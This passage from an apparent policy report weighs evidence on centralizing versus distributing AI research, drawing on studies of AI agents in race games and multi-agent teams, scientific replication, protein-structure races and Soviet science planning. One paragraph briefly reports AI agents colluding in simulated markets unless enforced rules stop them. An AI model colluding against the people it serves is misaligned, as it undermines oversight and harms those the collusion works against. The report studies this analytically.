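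Every player had exactly one rival, which is the experiment's biggest gap on the question of how many developers there should be. Without a group that played alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Each player's risk-taking also endangered only that player. In the models of Polborn and Gan, one developer's recklessness can ruin everybody, which might make real competitors more careful or more fatalistic than these players were.

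### More than two racers

A month later, a team that included both Fernández Domingos and Han repeated the race with language models as players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in two-player races and two of them, both small OpenAI models, in races with three, four and five players. The larger races came to 180 in total, with 6,120 decisions. This table gives the share of decisions that were Unsafe:

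| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players grew. In the separate two-player races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, much less often than with three players. But Pham and colleagues did not run two-player races that matched the larger ones, and they caution against attributing any of these differences to the number of players.

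One reason is that the payoffs change with the number of players. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 4/*N* − 1 points per round, where *N* is the number of players. That is 1 point with two players, a third of a point with three, nothing with four and a loss of 0.2 with five. When everyone chooses Unsafe, each earns 4/*N*, which is always positive. Adding players therefore makes caution less profitable, regardless of any effect of having more rivals. To isolate the effect of having more rivals, an experimenter would have to keep the reward for caution constant.

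The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of players. Telling a model that the company's executive loved risk, rather than hated it, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Some models may also have understood the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

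Human players varied much more than any single model did, covering almost the whole range from always Safe to always Unsafe. We can therefore infer little from these races about how a company's board would behave. They also don't resolve the disagreement between Armstrong and Polborn, because nobody has yet shown experimentally whether a fifth developer makes the others more or less careful.

### Errors in teams of AI agents

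How research is organized also matters when AI does the research itself. An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and responding to what it finds. Developers who use several agents must decide whether the agents will work alone, exchange messages or report to a coordinator.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that measured shared errors) compared these arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with matched computing budgets. The right-hand column below gives its measure of how errors spread, with a single agent set at 1.

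| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Independent agents let errors spread about four times as much as coordinated ones, but this is weaker evidence for centralization than it first appears. The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of what the agents wrote, and not a ratio of failure rates. Measured by the share of tasks solved, independent teams failed only about 18% more often than a single agent, and coordinated teams failed about as often as a single agent. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences between the teams, their measure of how much errors spread did not significantly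 predict success on its own.

"Independent" also has an unusual meaning here. The agents worked in isolation, and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. This is a fair test of what happens when nobody checks anything, but a poor model of rival laboratories, because they read each other's papers and test each other's products. Agents that debated as equals could challenge each other, and they solved slightly more tasks than coordinated agents did.

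The best structure varied a lot by task. In financial analysis, agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately, and a coordinated team scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, the coordinated team scored 50% lower, since the agents spent much of their budget sharing information that a single agent would already have had. Teams also helped less on tasks that a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the time, which was the study's most robust result.

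*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a simple calculation to show how a coordinator could reduce errors. Suppose four agents do separate parts of a job, each makes a mistake 5% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. Without checking, the job fails about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the failure rate drops to about 5%, the same as for one agent doing one part. Catching about that share would explain the fourfold difference Kim and colleagues measured.

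The same reasoning also suggests treating the 17.2 figure with caution. With *n* agents, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *n* times the chance for one agent. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had no more than four agents, so errors of this kind could at most have quadrupled the failure rate.

A coordinator can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors in teams of agents as infections. An error spreads if agents pick it up from their contacts faster than they drop it. In the centralized teams it tested, the estimated rate of recovery was zero, and the error eventually reached every agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts a related failure, in which the coordinator divides up a task wrongly and later checks miss the mistake because they are based on the same faulty plan. It also predicts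 that agents debating as equals will settle too early on a plausible wrong answer. These predictions fit what Becker and colleagues saw in human groups, where the central person could move everyone toward or away from the truth.

The coordinators of the centralized teams play different roles in these two sets of results. A coordinator who checks other people's work can filter out their errors, while one whose own claims go unchecked passes errors on to everyone. An AI project could try to get the filtering without spreading the coordinator's errors by having someone else review the coordinator's plans. Kim and colleagues also found that, on a web research task, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, so the coordinator's ability mattered less than one might expect, at least on that task.

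### From small groups to large organizations

Guetzkow and Simon described the five-person design as stripped of the complexities of large social groups. This simplicity is its main strength, because the experimenter can be sure that the network caused any difference between groups. The main weakness is that the design leaves out options people have in real organizations, where employees can phone a friend in another department and an overloaded director can hire a deputy. Unlike Leavitt's students, people in a research organization also have promotions, budgets and reputations to protect, which give them reasons to hold back bad news.

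The puzzles had correct answers that the experimenters knew, so groups could learn from their scores. A company that trains a frontier model has no such score for whether the model would behave well when nobody is watching. The findings about limited attention and copying are the most likely to apply to frontier AI research, because the director of a large organization also has limited time and researchers also imitate success. The size of the effects will probably differ. The network experiments also provide little evidence about who should own the laboratories, since one owner could arrange its teams in any of these patterns.

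Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built a system closer to the size of a real organization, with about ten thousand AI agents as researchers. They are led by a few hundred agents that act as principal investigators and apply for computing power. A human announces the topics and budgets, but nobody assigns work. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. In this report's terms, the system is a single project with many separate groups inside it.

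The human first asked for better ways to train language models. One lab reported that growing a large model out of a smaller trained one saved computing power. Another lab, which had no stake in that result, rebuilt the whole experiment and found an advantage more than twice as large, reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several labs that had never exchanged messages then tested a central claim behind the method and did not all agree, so the human funded more work to settle it. This shows that one owner can fund independent checks and get results that disagree. However, the topic was how to make AI more capable, and no lab had to report a result that would have stopped the whole project.

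Asaria and colleagues rely on enforced institutions because instructions alone may not work. They cite an experiment with AI agents in simulated markets, in which enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while telling the agents not to collude did not reliably reduce it. If companies behave at all similarly, a common rule with penalties would restrain them much more than a pledge.

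They have not yet compared their system with other ways of organizing the same agents. They propose to give the same topics and computing power to a group under a central planner and to a group with no institutions. A smaller study they cite made a similar comparison with 16 agents. Agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced more original and better findings than agents working independently on the same budget.

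## Statistical studies of scientific fields

Unlike the volunteers in the puzzle experiments, scientists spend years on questions that nobody can answer in advance. Economists and sociologists can use scientific publications to analyze thousands of discoveries at a time. Two such studies seem to conflict on the value of having many separate teams. Claims about drugs held up better in one study when unconnected teams had tested them, while the other found that biologists did worse work when another team might publish first.

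### Drug claims that robots could check

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. It compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a program in which robots exposed many kinds of cells to thousands of compounds at different doses. A claim passed if the data showed an effect in the same direction, so a random guess would pass about half the time.

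About 89% of the claims appeared in only one article each. Where the robotic experiments showed a consistent effect, these claims were replicated about 60% of the time, 19% more often than expected by chance. Claims that about seven articles had confirmed were replicated 45.5% more often than expected by chance.

Danchev and colleagues then measured how evenly the articles about each claim were divided among researchers. They used the Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality that Bostrom applied to wealth. It is zero if every researcher wrote the same number of articles about the claim, and it rises if a few people wrote most of them. In one of their examples, a small group wrote most of the ten articles supporting a claim, and the coefficient was 0.28. In another, the researchers who wrote six articles had contributed about equally, and it was 0.12.

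This part of the study covers 2,493 claims supported by more than one article. The odds of passing were 0.36 times as high in the most centralized communities as in the least centralized (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). A claim with a 75% chance of passing in the least centralized community would therefore have about a 52% chance in the most centralized. By the study's estimates, a claim with many supporting articles from a centralized community was about as likely to pass as a claim from a single article.

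One reason may be that researchers rarely contradict themselves. Two articles that shared an author agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for two that did not. Claims also did much better when the supporting articles used different methods, as one would expect if studies that share methods tend to share errors.

The main threat to this conclusion is that the truth of a claim may affect who writes about it. Many newcomers will find and publish an effect that is real and easy to reproduce, but outsiders may fail to reproduce a doubtful one and publish nothing, leaving only articles by the original group. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the robots' experiments, but that addresses only part of the problem.

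"Centralized" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in the debate about AI. A few people wrote many of the articles, but nobody had authority over the field. The study is therefore better evidence about independent checks than about who should decide whether to release a model.

### Races to solve a protein

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of each structure's quality. The study covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the database.

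To estimate how attractive a protein had looked before anyone solved it, Hill and Stein used only facts that were available at the time, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier articles about it. From these they predicted how often other scientists would cite the discovery in its first three years. The prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in citations, but it did identify the crowded problems. They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th):

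- About 10% of the attractive proteins were the subject of a race between teams, compared with 6% of the unattractive ones.
- Teams took about two and a half months less to get from data to a finished structure, out of a typical 1.8 years.
- The quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Scientists therefore did the poorest work on the proteins they considered most important. Careless researchers choosing popular topics cannot fully explain this, because the same lead scientist also did worse work on these proteins than on others. Large proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for size reduced the estimated difference in quality by only about a tenth.

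Attractive proteins might still be harder in some way that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, government-funded teams that aimed to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups published articles about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less to lose if somebody beat them to a result.

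Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups did work of similar quality on unattractive proteins. Both did lower-quality work on attractive ones, but the drop was 0.4 standard deviations larger for the ordinary laboratories. The ordinary laboratories also hurried their attractive projects, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer over theirs. By this estimate, competition accounts for a little over half of the original gap in quality.

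That estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, which is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups mostly chose smaller and less popular proteins. A survey experiment by Hill and Stein avoids this problem. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work. The scientists told about a rival expected to finish in 11 months, while those who thought they had no rival expected to take 17.

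The scientists with a rival planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, although they may have described themselves as more careful than they are. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, not including AI, had broadly similar results.

Several structural-genomics consortia worked around the world alongside other laboratories. Unlike those laboratories' funders, the consortia's funders paid them to cover the field instead of rewarding them for being first. For the AI debate, this suggests that changing what researchers compete for can reduce the harm from racing without merging the competing groups.

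### Independence and rivalry

Danchev and colleagues measure whether a claim is right after several articles have supported it, while Hill and Stein measure how good the first attempt is. Teams are *independent* if they don't share people, methods or data, so that one can catch another's mistakes. They are *rivals* if the first to finish gets most of the reward. Teams can be independent without being rivals, and vice versa.

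Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that a careful team reaches the right answer 80% of the time and a rushed team 70%, and that a field accepts whatever most of its teams conclude.

| Who studies the question | Right answer if teams are careful | Right answer if teams rush |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 80% | 70% |
| Five independent teams | 94% | 84% |
| Five teams that always make the same mistakes | 80% | 70% |

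Rivalry makes every team worse, but five rushed teams whose mistakes are independent can still do better than one careful team. Five careful, independent teams do best. AI companies that race each other using very similar methods could end up near the bottom right of the table, with the harms of rivalry and few of the benefits of independence. A single project whose teams all think alike would be at the bottom left.

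The example also assumes that all five teams finish and report their results. When teams compete for credit, a team that learns it has lost may drop the project, and checking the winner's answer usually earns less credit than finding a new one. This may partly explain why so many of the drug claims came from a single article.

Structural biologists later improved many of the rushed structures, which eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971. In the meantime, other scientists had to use the poorer versions. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for drug design. Correcting mistakes years later is even less adequate for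 frontier AI, because a flawed model can do serious harm before then.

Hill and Stein suggest letting teams compete at the start of a project and then ending the race. To work out a protein's shape, a team must first grow a usable crystal of it, which is difficult and unpredictable, so success is more likely when several teams try. Once one team has a crystal, the remaining work mostly requires care, and a second team adds little but pressure. Early structural biologists informally followed a similar rule, usually leaving a protein alone once another team had crystallized it. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

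Danchev and colleagues' results reveal a weakness in the suggestion. In Hill and Stein's model, the quality of a structure depends only on how long a team works on it, so a second team has nothing to contribute after the first succeeds. In reality, the second team might notice a mistake. For AI safety research, it might be better to let the first team finish without pressure and then pay an unconnected team to test the result. Some journals already reduce the pressure by promising to judge an article on its merits even if a competitor has recently published the same finding.

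Competition may also make scientists work harder and attract more talented people. Hill and Stein do not measure those benefits, and they do not conclude that science needs less competition overall.

### What outsiders do after a star dies

Independent teams can correct a field only if they are willing to enter it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whether dominant scientists keep outsiders away. The study identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared their specialties with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. The comparison covered 34,218 specialties in all.

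After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer articles in the specialty, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the newcomers had made up for the whole decline. The number of their articles among the most-cited 1% of all biomedical articles rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the specialty before. They studied its central questions but drew mainly on research from elsewhere.

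Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge such a prominent scientist. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of one of the more highly cited stars, but by less than 4% after the death of one of the others, which was not statistically significant. Weaker evidence suggests that fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's collaborators still controlled grants or journals.

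A single AI project could have the same problem even if no one forbids a line of research. If a famous research director is known to favor one approach to alignment, junior staff may not bother to propose another. The problem could be worse than in biology, where an outsider who disagrees with the leading scientist can at least apply for a grant and work somewhere else.

The main results also hold for the 185 stars who died suddenly, which suggests that they don't depend on dying scientists choosing their successors. A greater limitation is that citations measure influence, so the study cannot show that the newcomers were right more often. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few very large teams do most of the work. Training frontier models is similar. The findings may apply better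 to safety research that outsiders can do on smaller models.

### Small teams and new directions

New directions also tend to come from smaller teams, according to Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, using a score for how far each one displaced the work it was based on. For a paper, the score is

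*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, then *D* is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers used the new paper and stopped citing what came before it. A score near −1 means that they almost always cited it together with the earlier work.

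Small teams tended to score higher, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The difference appeared even between one person and a team of ten. John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggests in The Conversation that small teams are more willing to take risks because they have less money and fewer careers at stake.

However, teams choose their own size, and people with a well-understood plan may need more colleagues to carry it out. The disruption score also depends on citation habits. A paper with a short reference list can score higher just because later authors have fewer chances to cite something on it. A paper can also score as highly disruptive and still be wrong.

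In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans, who co-wrote the study, recommends that funders support many small and largely disconnected efforts, as venture capitalists do. A single owner could fund all of them, as with the Air Force's parallel designs.

### When scientists lose contact

Research teams can become too disconnected from each other. The First World War split scientists into an Allied and a Central camp, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their German and Austrian colleagues for years afterward. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using articles from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists.

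After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of home research. Scientists apparently did not know about the newer work, since journals arrived late and conferences excluded the other camp. Hostility doesn't seem to have been the main reason, because scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar research. The two camps also began to study different things, and the titles of their articles became less similar by about half a standard deviation.

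That variety did not make up for the loss of contact. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from what became the opposing camp, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less Nobel-nominated work. The losses were at least twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

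The main threat to this result is that the war disrupted science in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues allowed for disruptions that affected a particular field in one camp in a particular year, and found much the same effect. The effect also persisted when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But a field that depended on foreign research might also have depended on foreign instruments or chemicals, and losing those could have reduced its output too.

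A laboratory can therefore read everything its competitors publish and remain independent, as long as it tests their claims with its own staff and methods. Secrecy between AI companies is less complete than the wartime split, but if it has a similar effect, each company will miss some of the best safety research done elsewhere. It will also miss some capability research, which may slow the race. Iaria and colleagues measured how much scientists discovered, not how safely anyone used the discoveries, so their results cannot show which effect matters more.

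## Comparisons of planned and market innovation systems

The Soviet government owned its scientists' institutes, set their budgets and could imprison them. For about seventy years it competed with market economies, where many firms and universities chose their own research. This comparison is on a far larger scale than any experiment, but the countries also differed in wealth, trade and political freedom, so differences in their innovation may not be due to central planning alone.

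### The argument over planning science

Many British scientists in the 1930s admired Soviet planning, including the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Communist. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) blamed hunger, war and most disease on outdated political and economic systems, and argued that science implied "conscious control of the whole of social life".

Bernal admired research as willing cooperation in which "not orders, but advice, determine action". According to The Spectator (1949), he later held that modern research could be free and efficient only with some central, democratic planning. But scientists can't easily refuse advice from whoever controls their budget.

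The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that planning science was impossible. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of the pieces will fit together, and giving everyone a full duplicate set is only slightly better. The fastest way is for all of them to work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the others can look for the next step. Scientists do this when they read each other's published results and choose their next problem accordingly. Polanyi argued that a single director would reduce the group to the ability of one person, and that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

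Polanyi's argument does not support every kind of competition, because he expected science to halt just as surely if researchers could not see each other's results. AI companies that keep their methods secret are more like his helpers working separately on duplicate puzzle sets than those working together around one table.

Polanyi's evidence is weaker than his argument. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list, which he thought vague and trivial, and he believed the exercise had almost no effect. But the Royal Society could not make universities follow its lists, so the episode is weak evidence about planners who control funding. Polanyi also excluded research in industrial and government laboratories, and nearly all frontier AI work is industrial.

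Polanyi still wanted scientists to exercise some control over research. Established scientists decide who gets posts and what journals print, and he accepted that they would sometimes suppress original work for a time. He trusted this arrangement because each scientist can judge only a few neighboring fields, so nobody controls the whole. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but would moderate his conclusions.

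The economist Friedrich Hayek complained in *Planning, Science and Freedom* (1941) that scientists and engineers were leading the movement for economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle. Prices get around this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economize on it without needing to know why.

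Hayek conceded that, for scientific knowledge, "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", although someone would still have to choose the experts. AI research also depends on local knowledge. An engineer who notices a model behaving oddly during training knows something the directors don't, and prices won't convey this knowledge to them. A factory can use less tin when its price rises without knowing why it rose, but nobody can fix a flaw in a model without knowing what the flaw is. Hayek's argument therefore supports giving people close to the work the power to stop it more than it supports spreading research across several companies.

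### Japan and the Soviet Union in the 1970s

In the 1980s economists began to compare how whole countries innovate. *Systems of Innovation* (Soete, Verspagen and ter Weel, 2010) credits Christopher Freeman with introducing the idea of a *national innovation system*, which he defined as "the network of institutions in the public and private sectors" that develop, import and spread new technologies. Bengt-Åke Lundvall's broader definition includes everything in an economy that affects learning. Richard Nelson, who had earlier studied parallel designs for the US Air Force, focused on the institutions that support research and development.

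Lundvall argues in *Innovation System Research* that policymakers pay too much attention to laboratories and too little to what people learn on the job. He borrows Adam Smith's example of a boy who had to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

Freeman (1995), in *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective*, used Japan and the Soviet Union as contrasting examples:

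| In the 1970s | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending as a share of national output | 2.5% | About 4% |
| Military and space share of research | Under 2% | Over 70% |
| Share of research that enterprises did and paid for | About two-thirds | Under 10% |
| Links between laboratories and factories | Strong, often inside one firm | Weak, between separate organizations |
| Exposure to foreign competition | Intense | Weak, except in the arms race |

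The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research but fell behind in most civilian technology. Part of the reason is how it divided that spending. If more than 70% went to military and space research, less than 1.2% of national output was left for all other research, about half the Japanese figure.

Weak links between laboratories and factories also mattered. *Science Policy in the Soviet Union*, Cocks's study for the US National Science Foundation, discusses both the separation of science from industry and the centralization of research planning. An institute under one ministry might design a machine for a factory under another and never learn how the machine performed.

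Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry also steered the market by picking strategic industries for support, which Freeman considered a major reason for the country's rapid growth. Soete and colleagues see a similar coordinating role for the state in nineteenth-century Prussia, in South Korea and in China today. The companies that Japan's ministry coordinated kept competing with each other, so Japan's success is evidence for combining central priorities with separate firms.

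A comparison of two countries cannot isolate the effect of planning. ITIF's *Understanding and Comparing National Innovation Systems* (2025) lists finance, schools, labor markets, culture and taxes among the influences on innovation, and Japan and the Soviet Union differed in all of them. Divided Germany is closer to an experiment because its two halves had shared their industries and universities until 1945. By 1989, East German workers produced roughly a third as much as West German workers. However, East Germany was also a dictatorship, had paid heavy reparations and had lost many skilled people to the West.

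### Why Soviet factories avoided new technology

Macroresilience's *Invention Is Not The Same As Innovation* (2013) points out that Soviet institutes produced plenty of inventions but struggled to persuade factories to use them. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, and the economist Joseph Berliner explained in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976) why these bonuses discouraged change.

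Suppose that a new process cuts output by 10% for three months while workers install it, then raises output by 10%. The manager misses the target and loses the bonus for those three months. The planners then raise the target by 10%, so the manager earns no more than before. The new process may also need parts from suppliers who have their own targets to meet.

A factory that refused to change could not lose its customers to a rival. Berliner suggested that competition was more like an "invisible foot" that kicks conservative firms into adopting new methods than like Adam Smith's invisible hand. The Hungarian economist János Kornai added that Soviet-type firms had a *soft budget constraint*, meaning they expected the state to cover their losses.

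Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, which saves energy by turning molten steel directly into slabs, but by the late 1980s the Soviet Union made only about a sixth of its steel this way, while Japan made more than nine-tenths. Kornai later listed more than eighty revolutionary civilian innovations since 1917 and credited only one, synthetic rubber, to a socialist country. He chose the list himself, but a different selection would be very unlikely to reverse the result.

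A merged AI project would escape the "invisible foot" of competition, which would help if competition was pushing companies into hasty releases. But it could easily recreate a problem of Soviet planning, in which managers resisted new machinery because installing it could make them miss their output targets. If team leaders were promoted for reaching capability targets on time, they would have the same reason to resist an extra month of safety tests.

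### How Lysenko's theory survived the evidence

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, became famous around 1929 for chilling moist seeds before planting so that crops would mature sooner. The effect is real, but Lysenko claimed it would greatly increase harvests. He also came to believe that plants passed on changes they acquired during their lives, and he denied that genes exist.

Lysenko relied heavily on questionnaires from collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success, and he rarely made proper comparisons with untreated fields. The plant breeder Pyotr Konstantinov ran trials at dozens of sites over several years and found almost no average gain, but Lysenko dismissed the results. He also introduced new methods faster than critics could test them.

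Political support protected Lysenko, and he became head of the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences in 1938. Police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison three years later. In the spring of 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Communist Party's science department, criticized Lysenko in a lecture. Stalin sided with Lysenko, edited his August speech and let him announce that the party leadership had approved it. Zhdanov published an apology in *Pravda*. The authorities then dismissed many biologists, closed laboratories and removed genetics from textbooks.

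Soviet scientists noticed the mistake early, and their warnings reached the leadership. The mistake went uncorrected because the one man who could act on the warnings preferred the wrong answer. A faster channel, like the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, would have made no difference.

The state's control of jobs then helped the mistake last. A geneticist whom Lysenko drove out of one institute could not move to an independent university or a seed company. Soviet officials could see that American farmers were getting much larger harvests from hybrid corn, but Lysenko opposed the inbreeding that hybrid corn required.

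Much of the resistance came from outside biology. Physicists, who had more political protection, sheltered some geneticists in their institutes. In 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against electing an ally of Lysenko to the Academy of Sciences, and the members rejected the candidate in a secret ballot. Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected Lysenko, lost power a few months later. An official commission then exposed serious faults in the results from Lysenko's experimental farm. Before these events, Polanyi had estimated that the Soviets had stopped genetics research for 25 years, although the full ban began only in 1948.

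Scientists can hold a wrong view for just as long without a dictator enforcing it. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about half a century after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912. But nobody arrested its defenders, and they could keep collecting evidence.

### Copying the IBM System/360

Soviet officials made a more defensible choice in computing. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union produced many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. Sergei Lebedev's team in Moscow designed the BESM-6, a fast machine for scientists. Viktor Glushkov's institute in Kyiv made small computers for engineers, and a group at Moscow State University had built the Setun, which used three-valued digits instead of binary ones.

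Between 1967 and 1969 the Soviet government decided to concentrate on one family of general-purpose machines compatible with the IBM System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The main attraction was the huge library of programs written by IBM's customers, which Soviet users hoped to run. Lebedev objected, as did the designer Bashir Rameev, who preferred to cooperate with the British company ICL. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

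ICL would not have offered a very different technology, since its System 4 came from an American design largely compatible with IBM's. Many Western companies also copied IBM, but they could not stop Digital Equipment Corporation from selling small computers or Seymour Cray from building very fast ones. Soviet designers with an original idea needed a ministry to give them a factory. Some kept their factories, and the BESM-6 remained in production into the 1980s. Military customers also paid for an original line called Elbrus. Glushkov's small machines lost support, although small computers later transformed the industry elsewhere.

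It is hard to know how much the decision set back Soviet computing, which was already behind, partly because factories could not make enough reliable components. Choosing a standard had benefits, since every incompatible design would have needed its own software. The danger was in making the same choice for almost everyone, much as the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment gave up one of the two lines of development they needed.

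Central authority did not always produce coordination. Glushkov spent years proposing a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames the project's failure largely on feuding ministries, which he concludes behaved like capitalists. American researchers built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, with state money and close cooperation, which Peters likens to socialism.

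### Soviet success in physics and space

The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Its physicists won Nobel Prizes for explaining superfluid helium and for work that led to the laser. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet industry and technology transfer, describes a strategy of concentrating scarce resources on a few priority projects, which a government cannot do for every project.

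Priority projects also got stricter checks. The armed forces stationed their own inspectors in weapons factories. These inspectors could reject defective goods and did not answer to the factory manager, so they provided an independent check inside a planned economy. Civilian customers usually had to accept whatever the factory made.

Physicists had another advantage over geneticists in that Soviet leaders badly needed their theories to be right. In 1949 officials prepared a conference to condemn "idealist" physics, as the 1948 meeting had condemned genetics. They canceled it, by several accounts because the scientists building the atomic bomb warned that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics.

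Lysenko could always blame a bad harvest on weather, soil or fertilizer, but a rocket's failure to reach orbit is hard to explain away. Evidence about whether an AI system is safe is also harder to interpret than a failed launch, at least until something goes badly wrong. A centralized project might therefore be excellent at making AI more capable, where tests give clear answers, and still hold on to a mistaken theory of how to control it.

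### Central priorities with separate laboratories

During the Second World War, the United States also directed much of its research from the center. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, chose which military and medical problems mattered most and paid universities and companies to work on them. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat count more than 2,200 contracts in its records, worth over half a billion dollars at the time. The results included better radar and a fuze that set off a shell near its target.

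In the OSRD's search for malaria drugs, many laboratories together tested about 14,000 compounds, while a central office collected and circulated the results. This resembles Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, except that the government chose which problem to work on.

The OSRD also made mistakes. It spent heavily on trying to make penicillin by chemical synthesis, which did not succeed in time. Meanwhile, a Department of Agriculture laboratory and several drug companies worked out how to produce large amounts of penicillin from mold. The OSRD's mistake did little harm because it did not control all research on the drug.

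Gross and Sampat find that the places and technologies that received more wartime research funding produced more patents for decades afterward. The wartime effort also had advantages that few programs share. Almost everyone involved agreed on the goal, money was plentiful, and the war gave people a strong reason to cooperate. The OSRD closed in 1947, so it never had time to become entrenched.

*The Sources of Invention* (1958), by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, gives a reason not to let any central office control all research. It examined about sixty important twentieth-century inventions and found that more than half came from individuals working outside large company laboratories. The British Air Ministry turned down Frank Whittle's jet engine around 1930, and he ran one in 1937 with private backing. More than twenty companies rejected Chester Carlson's photocopying process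 before a research institute took it up.

The book covers successes, so it cannot show how many rejected ideas deserved rejection. Carlson and Whittle also needed large organizations to turn their inventions into usable products. An individual could build a crude photocopier at home but not a frontier model, so these cases, like the study of star biologists, are more relevant to small-scale safety research than to frontier model development.

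### Planning and dictatorship as separate causes

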